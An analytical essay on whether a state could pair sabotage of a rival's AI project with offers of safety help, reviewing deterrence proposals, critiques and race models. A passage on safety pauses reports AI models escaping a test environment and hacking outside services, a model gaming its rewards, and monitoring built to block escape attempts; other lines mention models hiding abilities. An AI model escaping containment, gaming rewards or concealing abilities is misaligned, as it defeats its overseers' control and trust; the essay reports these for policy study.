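# Pairing coercion against a rival's AI project with offers of safety cooperation

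## The proposal and where it comes from

One proposal for how a state could deal with a rival's advanced AI project is to pair coercion with offers of safety cooperation. The state would threaten or disrupt the project because it fears what the rival could do with the finished system. It would also offer to help the rival develop AI more safely, for example by sharing research results, methods for testing models, or procedures for handling an accident.

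The proposal combines coercion with cooperation because destroying a data centre only delays a project. The people, knowledge and motive behind it survive, and the rival government has good reason to build the next data centre quickly, in secret and with less testing. If the attacker was worried that the rival might lose control of its own AI, the attack may have made this more likely, and the attacker would suffer the consequences too. The offer of safety help should counter this by giving the rival a reason, and some of the means, to keep testing.

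### The terms, in one invented case

Suppose State A learns that State B is about to hand its AI research over to AI systems, and wants to stop it.

*Sabotage* is deliberately disrupting or damaging a rival's project by covert, cyber or physical means, short of open war. For example, A's agents might secretly ruin the run in which B is training its new model. *Coercion* is using threats or limited harm to change what another state chooses to do. Sabotage can serve coercion, but it doesn't have to. If B thinks an equipment fault ruined the run, A still gains some weeks, but B doesn't learn what A wants.

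Coercion can take the form of deterrence or compellence. State A deters state B by warning that it will disable B's data centre if B begins automated research. It compels B by demanding, under the same threat, that B shut down research already running by Friday. Either way, the threat needs an *assurance*, an explicit or implied promise that a state that complies will not be harmed anyway, because B gains nothing by complying if it expects to be attacked regardless. In this example, A would promise to leave the data centre alone as long as the automated research stays off.

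Now suppose A attacks. B buys new chips and restarts at another site. Rebuilding a project after an attack has set it back is called *reconstitution*. Before the attack, B had planned to test the new model for three months, but now it allows two weeks. B has cut its *safety margin*, the time and resources a developer spends on testing and safeguards beyond what capability alone requires.

*Safety cooperation* means sharing research, evaluation methods, incident information or procedures that help prevent AI accidents and loss of control. For example, A might give B a test for whether a model hides its abilities from the people examining it. A *confidence-building measure* is a more limited step, such as a notification or a hotline, that lowers the risk of rivals misreading each other. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence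 Research Institute, cites the Treaty on Open Skies as an example. Under that treaty, states flew reconnaissance planes over one another's territory to gain confidence about military activities there.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Most of the published argument about coercion against AI projects concerns one proposal, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), which Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang described in *Superintelligence Strategy* in March 2025. MAIM is a deterrence regime named after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Under it, a state that bids for sole dominance through AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeds.

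The argument is that superintelligence, AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, could let its sole owner develop weapons that undo nuclear deterrence. Rivals would therefore see a project close to superintelligence as a threat to their survival. They could sabotage it, because training the most advanced models depends on a fragile supply of chips and on very large data centres that are hard to hide. A state that understands this would expect sabotage if it raced, and so would hold back. The most worrying activity, on this view, is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems conduct AI research entirely on their own and design their successors.

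The possible responses escalate from espionage to covert sabotage, then to open cyberattacks, physical attacks on data centres, and broader hostilities. Hendrycks and colleagues compare the covert sabotage to Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iranian centrifuges. They say they are not advocating attacks. They argue that states will be tempted to use sabotage anyway, so it is better to give it some order.

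Much of what they propose for that purpose is cooperative. Rivals should discuss which projects they would find intolerable, and they could agree to inspections, other kinds of verification and even joint off-switches. The paper closes with the hope of a détente in which states eventually carry out a supervised recursion and share its benefits. MAIM therefore involves more than threats, but the cooperation in it serves visibility and control. Neither the discussion of the deterrence regime nor the conclusion includes an offer of safety help to a state whose project a rival has just damaged.

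Hendrycks returned to the subject in September 2025 with Adam Khoja, a colleague at the Center for AI Safety. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) call deterrence "an organic pathway toward cooperation". They argue that states won't hurry to open their data centres to inspectors without a strong reason, and that the threat of sabotage gives them one. They also argue that wary governments would reject a voluntary halt unless somebody could detect and stop violations. Reluctant states, they write, "may still be pressured through deterrence into stabilizing win-win arrangements".

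That is the closest the MAIM literature comes to the package, though the order is different because pressure comes first and produces agreement later. The pressured state gains relief from attack and a view into its rival's project, but no help with its own safety work.

Hendrycks and Khoja also hold that states cannot trust a rival's promise to use superintelligence peacefully. In their example, American assurances would not reassure Russia. Even if they are right, some offers from an attacker could still be credible. A promise to leave a compliant data centre standing is much smaller than a promise never to exploit overwhelming power, and B can check month by month whether A is keeping it.

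### The objection that mutual sabotage would not work

The best-known criticism, Wildeford and Delaney's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* (April 2025), checks whether AI has the features that make nuclear deterrence stable. A missile launch is unmistakable, and the victim can see it coming, knows who launched it and can almost certainly retaliate. AI development has no such moment, because a state can approach superintelligence in small steps, none of which obviously justifies an attack. It may also do some of the work underground or spread it across many sites. An attack could fail, and even after a successful one the developer could rebuild or move the training elsewhere.

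They also doubt that anyone would believe the threat. The American nuclear posture review of 2018 left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might therefore decide that the chance of American dominance was the lesser risk.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the nuclear comparison is the wrong test. Under MAIM, a state disrupts a dangerous project to prevent harm, not to retaliate for an attack, so it doesn't need an arsenal that would survive one. They say MAIM doesn't need attribution either, since the risk of sabotage can deter even if nobody learns who did it. They name the recursion as one red line and say that most projections put months to years between its start and superintelligence, which leaves time to act. A comment beneath Wildeford and Delaney's essay, written in the voice of the paper's authors, adds that official and unofficial talks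 and confidence-building measures could make the red lines clearer over time.

The reply on attribution is fair for deterrence, since anonymous sabotage can frighten a government. It does not hold when sabotage is paired with an offer of help, because a target that does not know who is attacking it cannot know whose conditions to meet. A state that wants to combine the two probably has to give up deniability, at least in private, and deniability is one of the main attractions of covert action.

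The reply on rebuilding is weaker. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that the threat is useful even against a state that races regardless, because that state has to spend heavily on protecting its project and has less left for research and development, which slows its bid for dominance. But they do not ask which research spending would be cut. A developer under attack and in a hurry might well cut money and time from testing, and the pressure would then reduce safety as well as speed. They also say that a rival confirms its belligerent intentions if it hardens its project while refusing transparency and negotiation. Perhaps it does, but a frightened government that has just lost a data centre might do the same.

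Researchers at RAND, an American policy research organisation, raised another difficulty. Iskander Rehman and colleagues, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, observed that a state which halts its AI programme loses about as much as a state whose programme a rival destroys. Why obey, then? A little algebra shows how much hangs on this. Let *V* be what finishing the project is worth to the target, *C* what it has left if it complies, and *p* the probability that sabotage succeeds. If a sabotaged state ends up no worse off than a compliant one, defiance has an expected value of

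*pC* + (1 − *p*)*V*,

which is greater than *C* whenever *V* is greater than *C* and the sabotage has some chance of failing. On those assumptions the threat alone never works.

Add an offer of help worth *S*, which the target receives only if it complies. Compliance now wins when

*S* > (1 − *p*)(*V* − *C*).

The more reliable the sabotage, the smaller the offer can be. If the target gets the help whatever it does, *S* appears on both sides and cancels, so an unconditional gift adds no coercive pressure, though it might still improve safety. Testing methods are worth most to a state that is still developing AI, and a demand to halt altogether would leave the target with little use for them. Safety help therefore fits better with a narrower demand, such as keeping humans in charge of the research.

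Hendrycks and Khoja respond to the RAND objection by arguing that a defiant rival would face escalating interventions, expensive defences, and the prospect of worse to come. That may be enough in some cases, but it doesn't increase the benefits of complying.

The other RAND objections concern the attack itself. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, a later essay by one of the RAND researchers, restates them, arguing that neither the United States nor China can hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons, and that intelligence about the other side's progress is unlikely to be good enough to justify starting a war. Offering safety help solves neither problem. If the threat is not credible, only the offer remains, and it is unclear what purpose the threat serves.

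### Cooperation as an alternative to racing

The cooperative half has its own advocates, including Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), whose *Against racing to AGI* appeared in July 2025, between Wildeford's critique and the reply to it. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI at least as proficient as the most competent humans in every cognitive domain. They argue that a powerful state should not hurry to build it before anyone else does, because hurrying is bad even for the likely winner.

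They present the argument as a game between two states, each of which either races or holds back. The payoff numbers only rank the outcomes.

| Own choice | Rival's choice | Own payoff, as advocates of racing see it | Own payoff, in the authors' final version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold back | Hold back | 3 | 5 |
| Race | Hold back | 4 | 3 |
| Hold back | Race | 0 | 0 |
| Race | Race | 2 | 1 |

In the version of the game used by advocates of racing, racing is the better choice whatever the rival does. It yields 4 rather than 3 if the rival holds back, and 2 rather than 0 if the rival races. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and both states end up with 2 when they could have had 3. The paper then changes three of the values. It lowers the value of a mutual race, which raises the risk of war and of losing control of AI, and the value of racing alone, because a lead may not amount to dominance.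 It raises the value of mutual restraint once deterrence and cooperation have reduced the dangers. These changes turn the game into a stag hunt, in which the best reply to a rival who holds back is to hold back, and the best reply to a rival who races is still to race. Each state's choice therefore depends on what it expects the other to do. This is a problem for sabotage, because a state whose data centre has just been disabled is unlikely to conclude that its rival is holding back.

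Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum discuss deterrence and cooperation one after the other, as two separate ways to make a rival less likely to race. They suggest only at the end, as "a hopeful possibility", that the two might complement each other. Deterrence would provide more time, and cooperation would improve the chances of solving the safety problems per unit of time, so each would make the other more valuable. They immediately add that deterrence could undermine most cooperation if it led to too much hostility. They conclude that states should pursue cooperation "with determination", but that whether states should pursue deterrence "remains uncertain at this point".

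The point about time is the closest thing in print to a rationale for the package, but it covers little. Safety progress is roughly the time available multiplied by the rate of work. If coercion doubles the time but the resulting hostility or haste halves the rate, safety progress stays the same. The paper also considers a regime in which the threat holds and development slows. It does not discuss the case the safety offer would have to deal with, in which deterrence has failed, an attack has taken place and the target is rebuilding.

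They think deterrence could hurt safety through what AI systems are trained to do, as well as through haste. States locked in a long standoff would want systems that favour their own side and can prevail over a powerful adversary, and training for that might encourage the systems themselves to seek power. They are unsure how much deterrence adds to this risk, since states would train AI to serve national interests anyway.

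Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung returned to the theme in October 2026 with Matthew Rendall in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung 2026). They name three dangers of racing: the rival may win, the race may start a war, and humans may lose control of AI. They think China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. They want the United States to put safety first, both on its own and with others, and to avoid provoking a race. Sabotaging a project whose owner is not yet racing would fit poorly with that advice.

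### Who has proposed the combination

No author appears to have worked out, in print, an offer of safety help to a state whose AI project is under sabotage. The parts exist, in literatures that mostly deal with other questions. (Controls on chip exports are a milder form of pressure, with a policy debate of their own.)

Research on preventive war concerns when a state will attack to avoid facing a stronger rival later. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash apply this research to AGI and set out the variables that raise or lower the risk of attack. Their analysis is more useful for predicting an attack than for deciding what the attacker should offer afterwards.

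*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) is the fullest treatment of assurance. Patell and Guest ask how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival, and they draw on research about how states make credible promises. They also point out that Hendrycks and Khoja declare trust impossible without considering whether a state could cultivate it. But in Patell and Guest's scenario the state that is ahead reassures those who might attack it, whereas the package requires the attacker to reassure its target after already doing some damage. In a footnote, they come close to the problem of the hurried rebuild when they say that governments that feel threatened might develop AI more and more recklessly to keep pace, though they are thinking of governments threatened by American progress rather than American sabotage.

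Neither Hendrycks and Khoja nor Wildeford and Delaney cite a case of a state sabotaging a rival's frontier AI project. Barnett and Scher list only nuclear precedents: American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's programme, Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's, and American cyber sabotage of North Korea's. They expect that much of the relevant history is classified, so the lack of a public AI case is weak evidence that none has occurred. Iran is the most useful of the three precedents because sabotage and negotiation overlapped there before the 2015 nuclear agreement.

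Barnett and Scher also come closest to asking the right question. One of the about 400 research questions in their agenda is what could move states from threatening each other's AI projects to a verified agreement. They suggest "credible non-aggression or benefit sharing" as examples but do not elaborate. They warn that reassurance would not be enough, because even if the United States and China could credibly promise not to seek dominance over each other, both might still rush towards superintelligence for economic reasons and build something they cannot control. They also list the question of how companies might share safety research across borders, but under a different scenario, in which governments mostly leave AI developers alone.

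## How an offer could slow a hurried rebuild, and when it could not

Whether a safety offer slows a rebuild depends on what the target decides after an attack. In the invented case, A has wrecked B's data centre and B is rebuilding at another site.

The six months B has lost are mainly an expense if nobody else is close to building such a system, but if A is building one too, B is now six months further behind a state that has just attacked it. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a model of the race to AGI, links this fear of coming second to developers' systematic undervaluing of the option to wait. Testing is a form of waiting, so they undervalue it too.

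How far behind B is also matters. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) model two states competing to deploy a powerful technology. In each period a state can wait and learn more, deploy a weaker version that it understands well, or deploy the strongest version it can build, which is more likely to win but also more likely to cause a disaster that harms both. A state with little chance of winning even if it cuts corners tends to hold off. A state that is behind but still capable, and for which losing would be very bad, gambles on the strongest version. If it catches up, it can be more careful. The model does not include sabotage, but it suggests that an attack that delays B by a few months could be worse for safety than one that leaves it little chance of winning.

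B also expects a second attack. A found the first site and may find the next, and the longer B takes to build, the longer A has to look. So B has two reasons to hurry when it decides how much testing to keep. B can't rebuild without chips, electricity or engineers, but an untested model will still run, so testing is an obvious place to save months.

The harm from that saving may not show for a while. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum explain it with a toy model by Carlsmith, in which safety research widens the range of capability that developers can handle safely, while AI research as a whole makes the most capable systems more capable. A developer has to track both and stop when its systems are about to leave the safe range. Hurrying leaves less time for safety research at each level of capability. The early part of B's rebuild may be fairly harmless, since B is repeating work it did before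 the attack. The danger grows once B passes the level it had reached before the attack and keeps going at the same speed.

Some experimental evidence suggests that people cut corners when they fall behind. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of participants choose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. An unsafe choice moved a player 1.5 steps instead of 1 and brought a larger immediate reward, but it raised the chance of a setback if the player won or tied. After five rounds, the game had a one-in-five chance of ending each round, so participants didn't know how long the race would last.

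Contrary to the main prediction, raising the maximum risk of a setback from 60% to 90% made no significant difference to how often people chose the unsafe option. In an exploratory analysis of 338 players, the most robust predictor of an unsafe choice was the opponent's unsafe choice in the previous round. Players who were behind also took more risks, but this effect was weaker and reached significance in only one of the two fullest regressions. No player was a government, and none had fallen behind because of an attack, so these results are only suggestive. If they carry over to A and B, A would slow B more by visibly restraining itself than by sending B evidence that hurrying is dangerous.

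### An illustrative rebuild

A package can affect B's choice by changing how many months safety work adds and how dangerous each month is. The example below uses made-up numbers to separate these two effects.

Suppose B's rebuild takes 8 months without safety work and 12 months with it, and each month carries a 5% chance of an attack that cripples the project. B then has a 66% chance (0.95^8) of finishing the hurried rebuild before such an attack. Adding the safety work lowers that chance by 12 percentage points, to 54% (0.95^12).

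| Case | Hurried rebuild survives | Cautious rebuild survives | Effect of caution, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case: 5% a month | 66% | 54% | −12 |
| Shared research halves the safety work (10 months) | 66% | 60% | −6 |
| A halves its attack rate for both | 82% | 74% | −8 |
| Both of these changes | 82% | 78% | −4 |
| A doubles its attack rate for both | 43% | 28% | −15 |
| A attacks a cautious rebuild at only 1% a month | 66% | 89% | +22 |

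Shared research and a lower attack rate each substantially narrow the gap in survival odds between a cautious rebuild and a hurried one. But even with both, the cautious rebuild is less likely to survive because it takes longer, as long as safety work takes any time and every month is equally dangerous. If A stopped attacking altogether, the two rebuilds would be equally likely to survive.

Help on these terms could still change B's mind, because B presumably also wants to avoid an accident. Suppose B regards both an accident and a crippling attack as total losses, and thinks a cautiously built system has a 5% chance of an accident. In the starting case, B should take the extra four months only if it thinks a hurried system's chance of an accident is above 23%. With shared research, that threshold falls to 14%. Halving the attack rate has almost the same effect, and doing both lowers the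 threshold to 10%. The offer would therefore sway a government that is moderately worried about AI accidents, but one that thinks the risk is 5% either way would still hurry.

### Pressure that depends on conduct

In the last row of the table, A attacks a hurried rebuild at the old rate of 5% a month but a cautious one at only 1%. The cautious rebuild now survives 89% of the time, and B should choose it even if B doesn't care about accidents. This is *conditional pressure*, which rises or falls with the target's observed conduct and so can reward safety work. Pressure that A applies whatever B does punishes safety work, because the work takes time and leaves B exposed to attack for longer.

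A doesn't have to go as low as 1%. To a close approximation, the cautious rebuild is more likely to survive when

*monthly attack rate if cautious* × *months if cautious* < *monthly attack rate if hurried* × *months if hurried*.

If a cautious rebuild takes 12 months and a hurried one takes 8, the attack rate on hurried rebuilds has to be about one and a half times the rate on cautious ones. For example, if A keeps hitting hurried rebuilds at 5% a month, the rate for cautious ones has to fall below about 3.4%. That threshold rises to about 4% if shared research shortens the cautious rebuild to 10 months. The more the help shortens safety work, the less restraint A needs to show, so the two halves of the package support each other.

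A could get the same ratio by raising the attack rate on hurried rebuilds above 7.4% and leaving the rate for cautious ones at 5%. Caution would again be safer for B, but B's best chance of survival would fall from 66% to 54%, and B would have more reason to hide the project from A altogether.

Sabotage without any such policy might even encourage haste. A cautious project runs for longer, employs more people and perhaps lets in outside testers, all of which make it easier to find. If A attacks whatever it can find, it could hit careful projects more often than reckless ones.

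This assumes that B believes A will hold back, and that A can tell a cautious rebuild from a hurried one. If A often confused the two, it would attack them at similar rates.

A can also make the help conditional. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) describes a pact in which a technology leader shares some discoveries with a laggard, and the laggard gives up one kind of technology in return. The paper shows that such a pact can sometimes hold without an outside enforcer, because each side does better by keeping it. Under this pact the laggard is rewarded for restraint, whereas in the rebuild example it only avoids a penalty.

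### How much time safety work takes

In the example, safety work adds four months to an eight-month project. Two companies gave some real figures in August 2026, after incidents with their own models.

Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that in July, OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company responded by pausing its latest models intended for release for two weeks of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model earns rewards for completing tasks. During the pause, it secured its research systems and extended its monitoring. Its largest planned run stayed on hold for longer, while smaller ones went ahead. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the large run restarted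 on 28 August and some smaller experimental runs were still on hold at the start of September.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company paused the higher-risk parts of reinforcement learning on unreleased models for "several weeks" while it built a system to detect and block attempts to escape. Earlier that year, in February, it had thrown away three days of training after noticing that a model was learning to game its rewards. In April it froze changes to its training tasks for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of them.

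Four months looks long compared with these figures. At a 5% monthly attack rate, adding two weeks to an eight-month rebuild would lower its chance of survival by about 1.5 percentage points, and adding a month would lower it by about 3. If caution had no other downside, A could make it worthwhile with a much smaller offer.

This probably isn't all that safety work requires. Both companies added these measures to existing safety programmes. Much of the work concerned containment and security, which is only part of what a developer needs to do before trusting a powerful model. The stoppages also covered parts of training while other work continued, so their length doesn't show how much they delayed the finished models.

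Safety measures also take computing power and engineers. OpenAI estimates that its monitoring uses computing power equal to roughly 20% of what the monitored models use to run. A company with spare chips can manage that, but a state that has just lost a data centre may not have any. If everything in the rebuild needed monitoring and B had no extra chips, eight months of work would take almost ten. Anthropic temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. B would want such engineers for the rebuild itself.

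The amount of safety work may also grow. In a later account of its incidents, Anthropic says that as models advance, it becomes harder to monitor them and to stop them from gaming their rewards. Shared research that halves the safety work on one generation of models might do less for the next.

These pauses show that developers in close competition will sometimes stop for a few weeks. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), OpenAI announced its pause days after Anthropic insisted that its own measures made slowing down unnecessary, and while both companies were preparing to go public. But neither company expected anyone to destroy its data centres during a pause.

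### What the example leaves out

The example treats every month as equally dangerous. A might instead watch for a particular step, such as the start of automated AI research, and attack only then. In that case B could do four months of safety work before the step at little extra risk. The example also ends at the first successful attack, but B could rebuild again. If B expects to recover quickly, it has less to fear from each additional month.

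A bigger omission is that B may be racing A, and perhaps others, for a prize that goes to whoever finishes first. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) finds that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead in performance greatly increases the chance of winning. If B believes it is in such a race, it might refuse to spend four months on safety even if A never attacked again.

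Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, quantifies this for three competing laboratories in a scenario where development at full speed carries a 75% chance of catastrophe, a figure that is not an estimate of the real risk. At racing speed, one more month of delay lowers the cumulative hazard (roughly, the monthly risks added up) by 0.083, while a month at a 5% chance of attack adds only about 0.051. A developer that faced these risks, had no rivals, and feared an accident as much as an attack would therefore slow down even under threat of attack. Gan's laboratories still race, mainly because they are competing for first place. Less than a tenth of the pressure to keep going comes from impatience and from each laboratory counting only its own share of the danger. If B's situation is similar, ending the attacks would not remove its main reason for haste.

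In the same model, safety effort is not very effective without extra time. When all three laboratories raise the share of computing power they devote to safety from 5% to 25% but keep racing, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 54%. Under a common slower pace, it falls to about 4%.

The rebuild example also assumes that safety work makes the finished system safer. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), which uses a similar framework, notes that nobody has measured how much hazard a given amount of safety research removes. It separates the danger of having a capable model, which accumulates every month, from the danger of training a stronger one, which comes with each advance. Delay gives researchers longer to prepare for the next advance, but it also prolongs exposure to the models that already exist. Gan shows that if all the danger accumulated monthly at a constant rate,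 slowing down would make things worse. B's extra four months therefore help most if B uses them before training the model it fears.

### When safer tools lead to more risk

A developer with better safety tools may use the added safety to work faster. Economists call this risk compensation, and because of it, sharing safety knowledge can do more harm than good.

In the rebuild example, suppose the B that regards an accident as a total loss expects a 25% chance of an accident if it hurries and 5% if it is careful. In the starting case, B hurries only if the risk from hurrying is below 23%, so it takes the full twelve months. Now suppose A shares a technique that reduces the risk from hurrying to 20% and changes nothing else. That risk is now below the threshold, so B hurries. The chance that its finished system causes an accident rises from 5% to 20%, even though the technique works as intended.

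If B had been going to hurry anyway, the same technique would have made it safer. That is essentially the condition in *Safety Not Guaranteed*. In one of Stafford and colleagues' numerical cases, a state that has not yet fully mastered the technology runs a 5% risk of disaster each time it deploys a version one step weaker than the strongest it can build, and they vary the risk of the strongest version. If that risk is below about 17%, both states always deploy the strongest version they can. Between about 17% and 20%, the lagging state can hold off. Above 20%, the leader can wait too, and both use the weaker version if the lagging state catches up. Research that cut the risk from 21% to 16% would make each use of the strongest version safer, but the total risk of disaster would rise because both states would be tempted to use that version at every stage.

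In this model, even a small safety improvement is certain to reduce total risk only when both states already deploy the strongest version at every stage, because they then have no caution left to give up. Otherwise, a small improvement can raise total risk, and only a large one is certain to lower it.

Stafford and colleagues also find that this depends on enmity, or how bad it would be for a state if its rival won. Greater enmity never lowers the total risk, but it makes states willing to gamble on more dangerous versions. They are then more likely to be gambling already when safety improves, so the improvement is more likely to help. A's attack probably makes B more reckless, and so makes the safety knowledge A sends afterwards less likely to backfire. Sharing with a friendlier rival that was inclined to wait needs more care. Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers sometimes hold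 back an incremental result until the work can reduce the danger substantially, or concentrate on making a less powerful version safer so that states choose it instead.

A recent model makes it clearer which kind of help is which. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study two firms that can advance at any speed up to a maximum while safety advances at a fixed, slower rate. If either firm gets ahead of safety, both face a risk of disaster. They say the results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. Let *g* be the speed of safety progress as a fraction of the maximum speed of development, *α* the rate at which a firm's profit grows with its own capability, and *β* the rate at which it shrinks with its rival's. In the simplest version, the hazard is constant whenever capability is ahead of safety. The firms can then keep pace with safety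 indefinitely if the hazard is at least

(1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*),

and racing flat out stops being an equilibrium if the hazard is above

(1 − *g*)*α*.

With *α* = 2, *β* = 1 and *g* = 0.5, these limits are 0.5 and 1, so at a hazard of 0.9 the firms could settle into either racing or restraint. If outside help halves the hazard to 0.45, it falls below the lower limit. At least one firm would then gain by breaking away, and restraint collapses. If the help instead raises the speed of safety progress from 0.5 to 0.6 and leaves the hazard unchanged, the limits fall to 0.4 and 0.8. The hazard is then above both, and racing is no longer an equilibrium. Outside help therefore discourages racing when it speeds up safety progress, but encourages it when it makes running ahead of safety less dangerous.

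In the rebuild example, the technique that made hurried systems safer was the first kind of help, and the shared research that shortened the safety work from four months to two was the second. Real offers will often mix the two. For example, a better test for hidden abilities could shorten a full safety programme, but it could also make B more comfortable with a two-week check. A could reduce this problem by making the help conditional on a complete programme of testing, if B would accept that.

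Safety help also frees money, staff and chips for other uses. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023), which models competing developers, finds that an outright subsidy to a developer much more safety-conscious than its competitors typically improves overall safety, but a subsidy to one that is only somewhat more safety-conscious often reduces it. If B saves a year of research into testing because A has already done it, the gift itself does not stop B from putting its researchers on capability instead.

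## Why a state under attack doubts the offer

In the rebuild example, B chose caution because it believed A would attack a cautious project less often than a hurried one. A state that has just lost a data centre has little reason to believe this.

For coercion to work, the target has to believe both the threat and the assurance. In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, Schelling gives the example of a man with a gun whose threat, "One more step and I shoot," can deter only someone who also understands the unspoken "And if you stop I won't." He adds that an enemy who expects an attack regardless has more incentive to do whatever the threat was meant to prevent, and to do it faster. B's hurried rebuild would be an example.

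In deterrence, A's assurance gains credibility with time, because A keeps its word every day that B stays back and A doesn't shoot. Assurance is harder to make credible in compellence. If A orders B to retreat one mile, it can't show in advance that it won't demand a second, unless it has a long record of honouring such promises. Pairing sabotage with an offer is compellence, since A has already attacked and wants B to change how it rebuilds. The demand is also vague. Schelling points out that "Do nothing" is simple, while "Cooperate" is "inexact and open-ended". B might run three months of tests and still not know whether A is satisfied. Because coercers are tempted to revise their aims during a campaign, B also has to guess what A will want by then.

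Toda Peace Institute's *Reassurance on the Korean Peninsula* distinguishes the conditional promise that coercion needs from general reassurance, which makes states look less threatening to each other. The package mixes the two, because the offer of safety help sounds like goodwill but comes from the state that wrecked the data centre. B doesn't have to think A is friendly to believe the conditional promise, but it could still be suspicious of the help.

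### The assurance dilemma

Even a severe and believable threat can fail if the target doubts the coercer's promise not to punish it once it complies, as Pauly (2024) argues in *Damned If They Do, Damned If They Don't*, an article about coercion and Iran's nuclear programme. *When Do Threats Work?*, the introduction to Pauly's book *The Art of Coercion*, describes the *assurance dilemma*, in which the steps a coercer takes to make its threat more credible make that promise less credible. If A shows that it can attack any data centre in B's territory, B will take the threat seriously, but it will also see that nothing would stop A from attacking after B had complied.

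Pauly starts from the poor record of strong states at coercion. American threats have succeeded 18, 29 or 31 percent of the time, depending on how they are counted, and stronger coercers in general have got what they demanded 36 percent of the time. If strength and resolve were enough, these figures should be higher.

One explanation is that some coercers are insincere and intend to attack whatever the target does. Pauly argues that a sincere coercer may also end up punishing a state that complied. It may threaten the same punishment over several demands, so meeting one brings no relief. Schelling noticed this at home, where his vague threats of anger failed once one child told another, "Daddy's mad already." The coercer may also have allies or domestic opponents who can punish the target on their own. And a concession can give the coercer new information that leads to new demands. All three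 could apply to B. A may want changes in B's military policy as well as its AI policy, an ally of A may keep attacking, and test results handed over in good faith may show that B is further ahead than A thought.

Pauly looks for these fears in the records of states that were pressured over nuclear weapons. States have threatened sanctions or force to stop nuclear programmes at least 21 times, and he studies South Africa, Iraq, Libya and Iran in detail. His sources include South African government papers, captured recordings of Saddam Hussein's meetings, the archives of the International Atomic Energy Agency, and interviews with officials. He compares what leaders believed when they defied a threat with what the same leaders believed when they gave way.

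South Africa's government concluded that signing the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty would not end the sanctions, because foreign governments were also demanding an end to apartheid. The Reagan administration tried to keep the two issues separate until Congress passed broad sanctions against apartheid. Iraq destroyed its weapons programmes after the Gulf War but never gave a full account of them. Its leaders gradually decided that no amount of compliance would lift the sanctions, and Saddam told his advisers that Iraq could have "sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without inspectors".

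Libya made a deal to disarm in 2003. Muammar Qaddafi feared that the United States and Britain would attack him anyway, and Saddam's capture that year led him to ask for more assurance, which the two governments spent months providing. In 2011 their air forces helped rebels overthrow him.

Across the four cases, Pauly finds that concessions tracked the target's belief in the assurance more closely than its belief in the threat. This is good evidence that the fear is real, since much of it comes from what leaders said in private. It is weaker evidence that assurance decided the outcome, because four cases leave room for other explanations. South Africa, for example, eventually gave up its bombs mainly to keep them from a Black-majority government. Targets also concede more often than the dilemma might suggest. In the wider record, 15 of the 21 attempts produced some concession, though the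 count includes temporary and partial ones.

During the 1962 Cuban missile crisis, the United States promised restraint by pledging not to invade Cuba, and it secretly offered a benefit, the removal of its own missiles from Turkey. *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage*, the conclusion of Pauly's book, cites Soviet archives showing that Khrushchev was preparing to accept the pledge without the missile trade. Pauly concludes that the pledge mattered more, though he acknowledges that this is a minority view. If he is right, B may care more about an end to the attacks than about anything A could teach it.

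### Why strength makes the promise harder to believe

Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro, in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, tested the effect of power directly. They reasoned that a strong state expects to win a fight, so it is more likely to carry out its threat but can also more easily come back with another demand. A state could offset the risk of further demands with a reputation for restraint, which it earns by keeping its bargains and not pressing for more.

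In March 2018, a nationally representative sample of 1,028 Americans read about an imaginary crisis set in 2025. In the scenario, China demands that the United States recognise Chinese sovereignty over the Diaoyu Islands, which Japan administers as the Senkakus, and threatens to harass American forces in the region if it refuses. Some respondents read that China had military superiority in the region, and others read that the United States did. The researchers also varied whether China had kept a 2020 agreement with Vietnam over other islands or had pressed Vietnam for further concessions.

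On a five-point scale, Chinese superiority raised the credibility of the threat by 0.45 points and lowered the credibility of the assurance by 0.21. A record of restraint raised the credibility of the assurance by 0.35 and had no clear effect on that of the threat. It also made respondents about 13% less willing to resist the demand. So a coercer can apparently become more trustworthy without looking weak, at least to the American public.

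The respondents were not officials, and they were judging a threat that China had not yet carried out. The typical respondent thought China was as likely as not to follow through, so extra power could still make the threat more convincing. Cebul and colleagues suggest that where a threat is already credible, more power might add little to it while still damaging the assurance. A's threat is probably credible to B already, since A has shown that it can hit B's data centres.

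Rough equality between A and B ought to make A's promise more credible, because B could punish A for breaking it. *Contra Schelling*, a recent critique of Schelling's approach to coercion, describes an "asymmetric parity" between China and the United States, whose interests overlap too much for the world to divide into camps. An American promise to China might therefore be easier to believe than one to Libya.

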